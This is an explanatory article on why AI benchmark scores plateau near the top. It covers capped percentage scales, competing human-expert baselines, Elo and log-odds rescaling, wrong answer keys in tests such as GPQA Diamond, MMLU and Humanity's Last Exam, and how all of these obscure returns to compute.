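# Benchmark ceilings and real returns to compute above human-expert level

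## Compute, scores and human-expert baselines

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare systems with each other and with people. AI systems have passed the best human scores on many benchmarks, and their scores often stop rising somewhere above that level. A flat score can mean that the test no longer measures improvement, that the systems have stopped improving at the task, or that they are improving only at much greater expense. Forecasts of AI progress depend on which of these is true, because they assume something about how much the next large increase in computing power will improve AI systems.

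### A flat line at 95%

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the hardest part of a 448-question test called GPQA. Specialists wrote the questions at graduate level and tried to make them impossible to answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists human scores on the full test of 65% for people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field, and 34% for skilled outsiders who spent more than half an hour per question with full web access. Guessing gives 25%. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 39% on the Diamond questions when the test came out.

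Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a model from February 2026, scores 95.45% on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard. On September 1 it still ranked first, ahead of many newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was second with 95.20%, a gap of half a question out of 198. Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new models. Three days later Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, dropped the test from its composite index. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a separate run of the same questions.

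Other results suggest that progress continued after February, although this chart doesn't show it. The announcement that retired GPQA Diamond also put GPT-6 Astra about 85 Elo points above GPT-5.6 Sol on a private test of long office projects, which means Astra would win about 62 of 100 head-to-head comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

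Observers also disagree about the wider trend. According to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), whose expert panel reports every five years, concluded in November 2026 that building AI with ever more compute and data is running into limits. Ten days later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research and development, and that this improvement is getting harder to measure.

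### Five reasons a score stops rising

1. The scale ends. Nobody can score above 100%, so a system at 95% has five points left however much better it becomes. (Converting percentages to log-odds, a scale with no upper end, removes this particular limit.)
2. The answer key is wrong. A system that gives the right answer loses the mark if the key or the grader is mistaken, which puts the real ceiling somewhere below 100%. In an audit of six physics benchmarks, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) traced 63% of the examined error cases to flaws in the benchmarks.
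3. The questions are too easy. Once every strong system solves nearly all of them, there is nothing left on which a stronger one could do better. This can happen fast: Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that tests meant to stay hard for years now fill up in months.
4. Each gain costs more. The systems still improve with more compute, but the next equal step takes far more of it than the last. By one standard estimate of how training scales, which Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, use, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the training compute.
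5. The task has an optimum, and the optimum is near. A program that never loses at noughts and crosses has nowhere further to go.

A benchmark score can go flat because the test has a capped scale, errors in its answer key or too few hard questions. In those cases, a better test would show the missing progress. A score can also go flat because each further gain on the task takes more compute, or because performance is already close to the best possible, and then a new test of the same task would go flat too. Several of these five causes can operate together, and the flat score looks the same in every case.

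*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near its ceiling. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated, because a better method may still separate the models. By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks show saturation. The definition deliberately excludes human scores, because models can all exceed the human level and still differ measurably from each other, in which case the benchmark is still useful for comparing them. The paper takes the ceiling to be the highest score any model has reached. This makes the measure easy to reproduce, but it leaves open the question that matters here, which is why scores cluster where they do.

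### Compute and what it buys

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer performs, which researchers usually count in arithmetic operations. *Training compute* is the calculation used to build a model, and *inference compute* is the calculation used each time the model runs. A language model uses more inference compute when it reasons for ten minutes before answering than when it answers at once, and a chess program uses more when it has longer to think. Increasing either kind of compute tends to improve results.

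*Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. If a new training method reaches the old performance with half the operations, effective compute has doubled without a single new chip. (Fogelson and colleagues start from money rather than operations, so their version has a further factor for hardware, the number of operations a dollar buys.)

*Returns to compute* are how much performance improves when computing power is multiplied by a fixed factor, other things equal. The definition uses a factor rather than an amount because a thousand extra chips matter much more to a small laboratory than to a large one. It also requires a measure of performance, and the choice of measure can determine in advance whether returns diminish. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use the same coding models. One checks the model's work every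 few hours and wants it to be as accurate as possible over that period. The other wants the longest task the model can finish at a tolerable error rate. The first engineer's returns shrink towards zero because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the second keeps seeing gains from the same models, since task length has no maximum.

Most charts of AI progress plot performance against date. These charts alone cannot show returns to compute, because algorithms, data and spending all changed over the same period. Suppose, for example, that a score rises 20 points in a year and depends on the logarithm of effective compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year.

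- Credit the whole rise to those budgets, and ten times the compute appears to be worth about 33 points.
- Let algorithms add a 2.1-fold gain a year, which is that paper's own estimate, and the figure drops to about 21.
- Let them add a tenfold gain, the median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and it drops to about 12.

The chart is identical in all three cases. Looking up the right correction is unlikely to work either, because the individual estimates behind that tenfold median ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and the method is quite unreliable according to the paper.

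The factors are also not independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it accounts for (on a logarithmic scale) to changes whose benefit depends on scale, chiefly the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer behind today's language models. These changes help little at small compute budgets but a great deal at large ones. So part of the progress over time that a chart seems to show coming from new ideas may actually come from larger compute budgets.

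Flat stretches in the best score are just as ambiguous. On the Vals AI leaderboard, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94.44%, two questions behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at less than a third of the listed output price. Price is only a rough guide to compute, but getting almost the same score for much less money is a kind of progress that a chart of the best score by date doesn't show.

These definitions explain some of the disagreement between AI100 and METR. According to Constantin, the AI100 panel complains that fresh high-quality data is running short and that compute for the largest models costs too much. The panel expects the next gains to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, so it is pessimistic about physical training compute but fairly hopeful about the other factors in the product. METR looked at total progress. In its November assessment of the developer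 Anthropic, as summarised by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it found capabilities advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and no sign of strong diminishing returns. Both bodies could be right, because total progress can speed up while one input gets scarcer. If they do conflict, METR's evidence is more direct, and the AI100 panel itself warned that its report would already be out of date when published.

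The clean way to measure returns to compute is to change only the compute, for example by giving the same program more time to compute each move or answer. Researchers can do this easily in board games but much less easily elsewhere.

### What "human-expert level" can mean

Claiming that a system has passed human experts requires an expert score to compare it with, and at least four are in circulation for GPQA Diamond. The table lists each score alongside the earliest-released model on the Vals AI leaderboard that exceeds it. The 70% figure comes from *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026). The 81.3% figure deserves some caution because it comes from labindex, an unsigned aggregator.

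| Expert figure | Score | First model above it | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, full 448-question test | 65% | o1 (73.2%) | December 2024 |
| Experts, Diamond questions, per Romero and colleagues | about 70% | o1 (73.2%) | December 2024 |
| Experts, full test, discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards | 74% | o3-mini (75.5%) | January 2025 |
| Expert validators, Diamond questions, per labindex | 81.3% | o3 (84.1%) | April 2025 |

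The 65% figure is the most widely quoted, often next to Diamond scores, although it comes from the full test. The 81.3% is inflated, since the test's makers chose the Diamond questions partly because expert validators had answered them correctly. Without exceptions to that rule, the validators would have scored 100%. The choice of baseline moves the date when models passed the experts by only four months, because the models were improving so quickly. In a field where systems gain a point or two a year, a 16-point spread would move it by a decade.

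All four figures describe roughly the average specialist working alone. Other studies use different baselines. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which is a sensible meaning of "human level" but far below expert level. Romero and colleagues propose replacing the single baseline with a logarithmic scale that places tasks by the share of the world's population that would succeed at them. With base ten, each further level means a tenth as many people would succeed. Since nobody has tested the world's population, they use a language model to extrapolate from existing samples, so the scale can be no more accurate than those guesses.

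*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, recruited 24 specialists, had at least two people try each task, and used the best attempt on each task as its human baseline. This baseline is stricter than the best single expert's performance, because the best attempts on different tasks can come from different people. Forecasting research goes further by pooling several experts' predictions, which is how recent studies define "superforecaster level", according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025). The paper also describes a contest in which AI systems compete against groups of about ten.

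Human-expert baselines also differ in whether the experts can use AI. *TasteVal* barred its specialists from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build working AI agents, gave its human participants about four hours and let them use Claude Code, a coding assistant, running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The AI system, running on the same model, trailed the stronger of two human attempts on most tasks. This result helps show what a person adds to Opus 4.8, but not whether Opus 4.8 has surpassed unaided people. This kind of baseline also rises with every new model, so AI systems may surpass it very late or never.

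Even among people of the same type, test conditions can decide whether a model beats them. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited the papers behind 101 benchmarks that ask questions about images. Fifty-two reported no human score, and only one of the rest mentioned a time limit. The study then gave 960 such questions to 20 AI models and to people under four sets of conditions. People who saw the image for 80 milliseconds, and the question only afterwards, got 66.9% right, while people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Thirteen models beat the first group and six beat the second.

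One published human score, on a test of small visual details, was 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants scored 60.6% under the best of the four conditions. Kang and colleagues don't treat this as a refutation, because their participants had a fixed display and answered only a sample of the questions in a changed format. Most of the participants were also ordinary people recruited online. How far conditions would shift an expert's score on a science test is a separate question, though the GPQA figures already differ by more than those two groups did.

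Better baselines are expensive, especially for long tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost a million dollars.

### The Elo scale

Head-to-head contests need neither a human baseline nor a maximum score. The usual way to turn their results into numbers is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Each player has a rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts the result:

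expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. With a gap of 100 points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%. It rises to about 91% with a gap of 400 points and 99% with a gap of 800. Frequent draws complicate the ratings of the strongest chess programs, as discussed later.

The formula comes from a simpler one, the Bradley–Terry model. Give every player a positive strength s, and let player A's chance of beating player B be s_A / (s_A + s_B). The odds, meaning the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, are then just s_A / s_B. Now define a rating as 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength. The ratio of strengths becomes a difference of ratings, and the Elo formula drops out:

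log10(odds) = gap/400

Elo is a log-odds scale. Every 400 points of rating difference multiply the stronger player's odds by ten, and about 120 points double them, wherever the two players stand on the scale. Gaps add up, so if A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, A's expected score against C is 76%. Predictions depend only on these gaps, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. A rating measures strength relative to the available opponents, not distance from perfect play.

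The rating scale has no upper limit, but people's ability to judge the answers may have one. In March 2026, the top models from four companies were rated between 1,481 (OpenAI) and 1,503 (Anthropic) on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer, according to Stanford HAI. A 22-point gap gives the higher-rated model an expected score of 53% against the lower-rated one. The models may have been that similar, or voters may have been unable to tell one very good answer from another, which would keep the ratings close even if the models differed widely.

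## How a score capped at 100% hides steady progress

The formula that turns an Elo gap into an expected score also works for tests, with the difficulty of the questions in the opponent's place. A system whose ability matches the difficulty scores 50%, and its score climbs towards 100% as its ability pulls ahead. This S-shaped relationship is the logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is ability minus difficulty, and e is about 2.718. One unit of x corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

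### Five equal steps

Suppose a system starts at 50% and gains one unit of ability every time its compute rises tenfold.

| Compute | Score | Gain in points | Odds of success | Error rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 50.0% | | 1 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 10× | 73.1% | 23.1 | 2.7 | 26.9% | 0.57 |
| 100× | 88.1% | 15.0 | 7.4 | 11.9% | 0.92 |
| 1,000× | 95.3% | 7.2 | 20 | 4.7% | 1.32 |
| 10,000× | 98.2% | 2.9 | 55 | 1.8% | 1.75 |
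| 100,000× | 99.3% | 1.1 | 148 | 0.67% | 2.17 |

Every step in this example adds the same amount of ability and multiplies the odds of success by 2.7, so improvement never slows. But the first step raises the score by 23 points and the last raises it by about one, or two questions on a test the size of GPQA Diamond.

Real scores follow this shape only roughly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which puts many models and tests on one ability scale, uses such a curve mainly because it is simple. Fogelson and colleagues offer a reason to expect a similar curve. A language model writes answers in small pieces called tokens. Suppose an answer needs T tokens, one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, and the model gets each token right with probability e^(−L). Here L is the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, excluding the part that no model could remove. The chance of a correct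 answer is then e^(−LT), and when errors are rare the error rate is close to L × T. Loss falls as a power of training compute, so the logarithm of the error rate falls in a straight line against the logarithm of compute.

That derivation treats tokens as independent and ignores a model's ability to notice and fix its own mistakes. It also gives a slightly lopsided S-curve instead of the logistic curve. The worked example assumes a steeper slope than the training estimate quoted in the previous section implies. Near the top of the table, ten times the compute cuts the error rate by about 63%, compared with about 30% under that estimate.

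### Log-odds, error rates and nines

The simplest fix is to plot log-odds instead of percentages. The odds in the table then fall on a straight line, because each step multiplies them by the same factor.

Plotting the error rate on a logarithmic scale has nearly the same effect and is easier to explain. It works best for scores near 100%. In the table, the error rate falls by a factor of 1.9 in the first step and 2.7 in the last, so the line bends a little before it straightens.

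Engineers often count "nines" of reliability, where 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. This is the same logarithmic error scale in different units. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that progress there was a "march of nines" in which each nine takes the same amount of work. He estimated that Tesla got through two or three in those five years. If compute were the only input, each further nine in the worked example would need about 200 times as much compute as the one before.

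Nines can separate systems that look identical in percentages. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three small language models on school maths problems built from templates with changing names and numbers. On one template, with the majority vote of 16 tries taken as the answer, all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time. Their failure rates ranged from 0.025% to 0.061%, a 2.4-fold difference but a gap of only about 0.04 percentage points.

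Measuring reliability to several nines takes many runs. A tester needs about ten million to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate. Kim and colleagues reduced the number needed by using the fact that failures cluster on certain inputs. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's failures came when a particular fraction was 2/7. Testing such inputs more often, and correcting for this afterwards, cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156, though usually by less than ten.

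None of these adjustments changes the order of the systems. In log-odds, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview still leads many newer models on GPQA Diamond. A capped scale shrinks differences, but a better system can still get a few more questions right. So the cap alone does not explain that flat line, and there must be another cause, such as wrong answers in the key.

### Why rivals converge on a capped score

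A cap also distorts comparisons between developers. Fogelson and colleagues ask whether developers on a small fixed budget will catch up with those whose spending keeps growing. Both benefit from better chips and better algorithms, but the big spender's effective compute grows by a larger factor each year. The growth rates in their appendix are 1.36-fold a year for hardware, 2.8-fold for algorithms and threefold for extra spending. Applied to the worked example, with both developers starting at 50%, they give:

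| Years | Compute ratio | Big spender | Fixed budget | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 89.2% | 76.2% | 13 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 243 | 99.5% | 94.8% | 4.7 | 11 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 99.997% | 99.7% | 0.3 | 118 |

After ten years the scores are almost equal, although the fixed-budget model fails 118 times as often.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that this must happen on any bounded measure, assuming that performance is a smooth function of compute and never falls as compute rises. Both developers approach the same upper limit, so the performance gap between them shrinks to zero. This holds for any two exponential growth rates.

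On an unbounded measure, by contrast, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. More precisely, performance divided by log log C must tend to zero. In base 10, log log C rises only from 1 to 2 as compute goes from 10^10 to 10^100 operations. The proof also requires that, from some point on, the slope of performance against log log C only rises or only falls.

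The double logarithm appears because compute grows exponentially. If one developer's compute grows as a^t and the other's as b^t, their logarithms are t × log a and t × log b. The difference between these keeps growing, but their ratio is fixed, so taking a second logarithm gives a constant difference. The gap between the developers therefore stays constant forever on a measure that grows exactly like log log C, and widens forever on one that grows like log C, as log-odds do in the worked example.

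Suppose the two software engineers from the previous section give a model coding tasks made up of steps that must all succeed, and a new model raises the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9%. The first engineer checks the work every ten steps, so the success rate between checks rises from 90% to 99%, and no later model can add more than one percentage point. The second engineer cares about task length, and the longest task the model finishes half the time grows from 69 steps to 693. The time-horizon measures discussed later are based on this idea. The second engineer will always have a reason to pay for the best model, even though a cheap one will eventually serve the first just as well.

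The result for bounded measures is close to a truism, because it follows from the ceiling alone, without any facts about AI. That makes it a useful warning that convergence between the percentage scores of expensive and cheap models is very weak evidence that their abilities are converging.

The result also concerns the long run. Fogelson and colleagues point out that such gaps widen before they close, and that closing can take many years. A small lead can still be decisive when the best system wins the whole prize, such as a contract. Gains can also level off on a scale with no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues cite research on board games in which Elo ratings level off as programs get more time to search.

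### What the saturation index counts

Akhtar and colleagues, who judged 29 of 60 language benchmarks to be saturated, used an index that runs from 0 to 1. It compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

index = exp(−R²)

Tightly bunched scores give a small R and an index near 1. The 29 benchmarks have an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of them are at 0.9 or above.

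For example, the top five scores on Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems, run from 98.2% to 99.2%. The standard error is 3.4 points, so R is about 0.3 and the index is 0.92.

The standard error is as large as 3.4 points because Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions, 500, with its square root, about 22, so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the comparison. With all 500 questions counted, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index 0.14, which they would class as low saturation. When they tested this choice across all 60 benchmarks, the ranking barely changed, but only 11 benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five classes. The count of 29 therefore depends heavily on this choice.

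The index also measures only how closely scores bunch together, and they can do so well below the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe that as stagnation of the models. At least one of the 29 benchmarks therefore had plenty of room left on its scale.

### Requiring the right answer every time

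Another way to spread out scores bunched near 100% is to set a stricter standard for success on the same questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The strictest measure is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on all four tries, which takes 16 correct answers.

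The top five of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but 80.5% to 92.4% on the strict measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on single tries (97.8% to 91.2%) and by 29.4 points on the strict measure (92.4% to 63.0%). Refusals and other missing answers explain a small part of the strict-measure gap, since Opus 5.5 would have reached 67.4% if they had counted as correct.

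Much of that wider gap was already visible in the single-try error rates, where Opus 5.5 failed four times as often as Astra. On the strict measure, it failed 4.9 times as often. Requiring 16 right answers mostly moves the scores down to the middle of the scale, where the same ratio of error rates covers more percentage points.

Repeated tries do add something that no rescaling could recover, which is how the failures are spread. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model, scored 97.3% on single tries, half a point below Astra. With four tries and only one success needed, Sol did slightly better, by 98.4% to 97.9%. On the strict measure it was 5.5 points worse. Astra tends to fail the same few questions every time, while more of Sol's failures are occasional slips. (The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order of the two could change.)

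*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) shows the same effect on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Four models with accuracies within 2.8 points of each other differed by up to 11.1 points in the share of problems they solved reliably. Across all the models tested, accuracy and reliability still gave similar rankings, so measuring reliability separately matters mainly when models have similar accuracies.

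The strict measure also makes returns to inference compute easier to see. With high rather than low reasoning effort, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 4.7 points higher on single tries and 17.4 points higher on the strict measure. Almost none of the 17.4-point gain came from the purely visual tasks, where the score rose by 3.1 points, compared with 42.4 on maths and rule-following.

The test is a limited measure of everyday reliability because its makers kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. Failure rates on ordinary questions should be lower. People working alone got 90.8% of the original questions right, but Kelly and colleagues never asked anyone to repeat them or to answer the variants, so nobody knows whether a person would beat 92.4% on the strict measure.

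### No scale is neutral

The same table shows diminishing, constant or increasing returns to compute depending on the measure, so we can't conclude from it that log-odds show the true returns and percentages hide them. Each tenfold increase in compute raises the score by fewer percentage points than the last, but raises the log-odds by the same amount. The average number of questions per failure rises by more each time, from 2 to 4, 8, 21, 56 and 149.

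*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes this as a general problem for measuring AI progress, which can be exponential on one fairly natural scale and linear on another. The paper uses chess as an example. If a program gains 100 Elo points a year, its progress is linear in Elo, but its underlying strength in the Bradley–Terry model grows exponentially, by 78% a year. Its expected score against any fixed opponent flattens out near 100%.

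Logarithmic scales can mislead by magnifying tiny differences. On Math-500, a model that scores 98.2% gets nine questions wrong, and one that scores 99.2% gets four wrong. The second model's odds of success are more than double the first's, an improvement that would take between six and seven times the compute in the worked example. But the difference is only five questions, which luck or a few mistakes in the answer key could explain. The scale also breaks down at a perfect score, where the log-odds are infinite no matter how short the test is.

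How much an improvement is worth depends on how people use the system, and percentage points are sometimes the right unit for measuring it. If every failure does the same harm and nothing else changes, going from 98% to 99% prevents as much harm as going from 50% to 51%. A logarithmic scale would make the first improvement look far more valuable, but it is better for judging whether a system is still improving steadily with compute, provided that the system's odds of success follow a power of compute.

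### When the last percent matters

Suppose an undetected mistake costs $10, and a person can check an answer reliably for 50 cents. Checking pays as long as the system is wrong more than 5% of the time. If accuracy improves from 80% to 95%, the user still has to check every answer. Above 95%, the user can stop checking, and each further percentage point saves 10 cents per answer. If a mistake costs $1,000, the user has to keep checking until the system reaches 99.95%. Karpathy makes the same distinction between casual programming, where errors do little harm, and production code, where one mistake could leak millions of people's personal data.

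Even a low failure rate produces many failures when a model handles enough queries. Kim and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking avoided violations on 99.94% of the company's internal safety tests, which still leaves more than 500 violations per million queries. Fogelson and colleagues add that the harm from each failure may grow as models become more capable. In that case, total harm could rise even while the failure rate falls.

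The last percent matters much less when the system is already good enough for its purpose. A chess program on any budget smartphone can beat the world champion, so a stronger one doesn't help someone who only wants to beat people.

A lower error rate can also matter less when software can check the answers automatically, as with a computer-checked proof, because the system can try again after a wrong answer. If a model is right 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it would fail three times in a row only once in a thousand. But failures are often not independent. On *Humanity's First Exam*, three extra tries raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by only 0.1 points.

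## Wrong answer keys and chance variation near the top of a test

Suppose a share e of a test's answer keys are wrong and a system answers a share a of the questions correctly. If its answers never match a wrong key, then

observed score = a × (1 − e)

Even a perfect system can't score more than 1 − e, which is 95% if one key in twenty is wrong. Three systems would do as follows on such a test:

| True accuracy | Observed score | True error rate | Observed error rate | True log-odds | Observed log-odds |
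|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.5% | 10% | 14.5% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 94.1% | 1% | 5.9% | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 99.9% | 94.9% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 6.9 | 2.9 |

The true error rate falls a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, but the observed rate falls less than threefold. Log-odds don't correct for this time's distortion, because they measure distance from 100%, which no system can reach here. The true log-odds rise by more than 2 at each step, while the observed ones rise by 1.0 and then by 0.2. Someone who saw only the observed scores would conclude that progress had almost stopped.

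Dividing the observed score by 1 − e, where e is the fraction of answer keys that are wrong, recovers the true accuracy, but near the ceiling this requires a very precise value of e. For a system that scores 94%, the true error rate is 2.1% if 4% of the keys are wrong, 1.1% if 5% are, and 0.5% if 5.5% are.

Testers rarely know e that well. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, puts the accuracy of its labels at 97.1%. That figure comes from 197 clips checked by one listener, so chance alone makes it uncertain by about a percentage point, and three of the listener's verdicts were wrong. This uncertainty hardly matters yet, because the best model in the paper scores 86%, but it would matter a great deal for a model at 96%.

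Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 95.45% on GPQA Diamond, missing nine of the 198 questions. If the answer key is wrong on all nine, its error rate is 4.5%, which is no worse than in other well-known tests, so wrong keys could explain most of the plateau in scores. GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% suggests that at most about seven keys are wrong, unless the model sometimes gave the same wrong answer as the key. The scores alone don't show how many of the remaining misses are the models' own mistakes.

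### Audits of older tests

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, including wrong answer keys, unclear wording and multiple right answers. For this estimate, 14 experts rechecked 100 questions in each subject. Virology was the worst, with 57 flawed questions.

Removing the flawed questions changed the rankings. Llama 3.1 405B came eighth of ten leading models on the full virology set with 57%, but tied for first with 93% on the sound questions alone. However, there were only 43 sound questions, and the ten models' scores on them ranged from 86% to 93%, a difference of three questions, so much of the new order could also be due to chance.

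The share of flawed questions in an audit usually overstates e, because an unclear question can still have the right key. On the virology test, 57% of questions were flawed, so the formula would cap scores at 43%, but the ten models originally scored between 55% and 60%.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from 15 older tests to make what they call platinum benchmarks, on which a score of 100% should be possible. They gave every question to several leading models and inspected by hand each one that at least one model got wrong. Then they corrected wrong keys and removed badly written questions. The share of model errors that came from the tests themselves varied enormously:

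- It was 77% on SVAMP, a set of simple maths word problems, where the average model's errors fell from 18.8 to 4.3.
- On GSM8K, the school maths test, it was 48%.
- On two logic tests whose questions came from a computer program, it was zero.

About half of the failures on GSM8K were real model errors, although many developers had blamed the test and moved on. The models also differed more than they had appeared to before the label noise was removed. Average error rates across the cleaned language tests ranged from 0.75% for the best model to 11.09% for the worst. Some failures followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the earlier one more than 85% of the time.

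Inspecting only the questions that at least one model missed saves a lot of work, but it can't find a wrong key that matches every model's answer. Auditors also make mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues compared their labels with those of Gema and colleagues on 100 shared questions and found one case in which an expert had replaced a correct key with a wrong one.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors from GSM8K and from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, reappear in later benchmarks, sometimes across many generated variants of the same question.

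### Why hard tests collect wrong keys

Developers often make a test hard by removing every question that current models can answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, used this method. It nearly always keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have wrong keys. If the model used as a filter solves half of the sound questions, wrong keys make up about 10% of the finished test. That share rises to 34% if the model solves 90% of them, and to 84% if it solves 99%. Expert review can remove some of these errors, but the share of wrong keys grows as filtering models improve.

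The same arithmetic affects audits that examine only the questions models fail. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* attributes 148 of 152 such cases on three tests drawn from public sources to the benchmark or its grader, and only four to the model. The models had so few real failures left that errors in the tests or their grading made up nearly all the recorded ones. The resulting 97% is a share of the failed questions examined, not of all the questions on the tests.

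Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all of Humanity's Last Exam in *HLE-Verified*. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the reference reasoning, which doesn't affect scores. The table gives percentage scores on the text-only questions, and its last two columns cover only those where the question or answer changed.

| Model | Full test, before | Full test, after | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after |
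|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Most models gained about a quarter as much on the full test as on the repaired questions, which suggests that about a quarter of the test needed repair. The repairs didn't change the order of the models on the full test, and the gap between best and worst narrowed only slightly, from 20.5 points to 19.2. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first. The new keys may be slightly biased towards answers that models tend to give, since models helped to check answers and propose repairs, although experts made the final decisions.

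Relabelling can also widen the gap between models' scores. On the physics part of the same exam, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 both scored about 47%, a quarter of a point apart, before the audit in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*. Afterwards they scored 78.7% and 75.7%. When each model got four tries and needed only one success, the gap was nearly 8 points.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, had errors in 42% of its problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed in June 2026, which left 338. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all scores rose and the rankings stayed similar. In Tier 4, the hardest part, 19 of the original 50 problems were corrected or removed. If correct answers to those 19 earned nothing, a perfect solver would have scored 62% on the old version, and GPT-6 Astra's 98% would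 have been impossible.

Programming benchmarks use hidden software tests instead of an answer key. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from real open-source projects, each screened by three experts before release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks reviewed, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. One task, for example, describes a new feature without naming any functions, but its hidden tests reject every solution that lacks a function called get_annotation.

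Those flawed tasks make up about 82 of the 500, so the real ceiling would be roughly 84%, or lower if the unaudited tasks have flaws too. The best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. The ceiling could explain much of this slowdown, because 80.9% is already about 97% of the achievable score.

### Keys written by people weaker than the system

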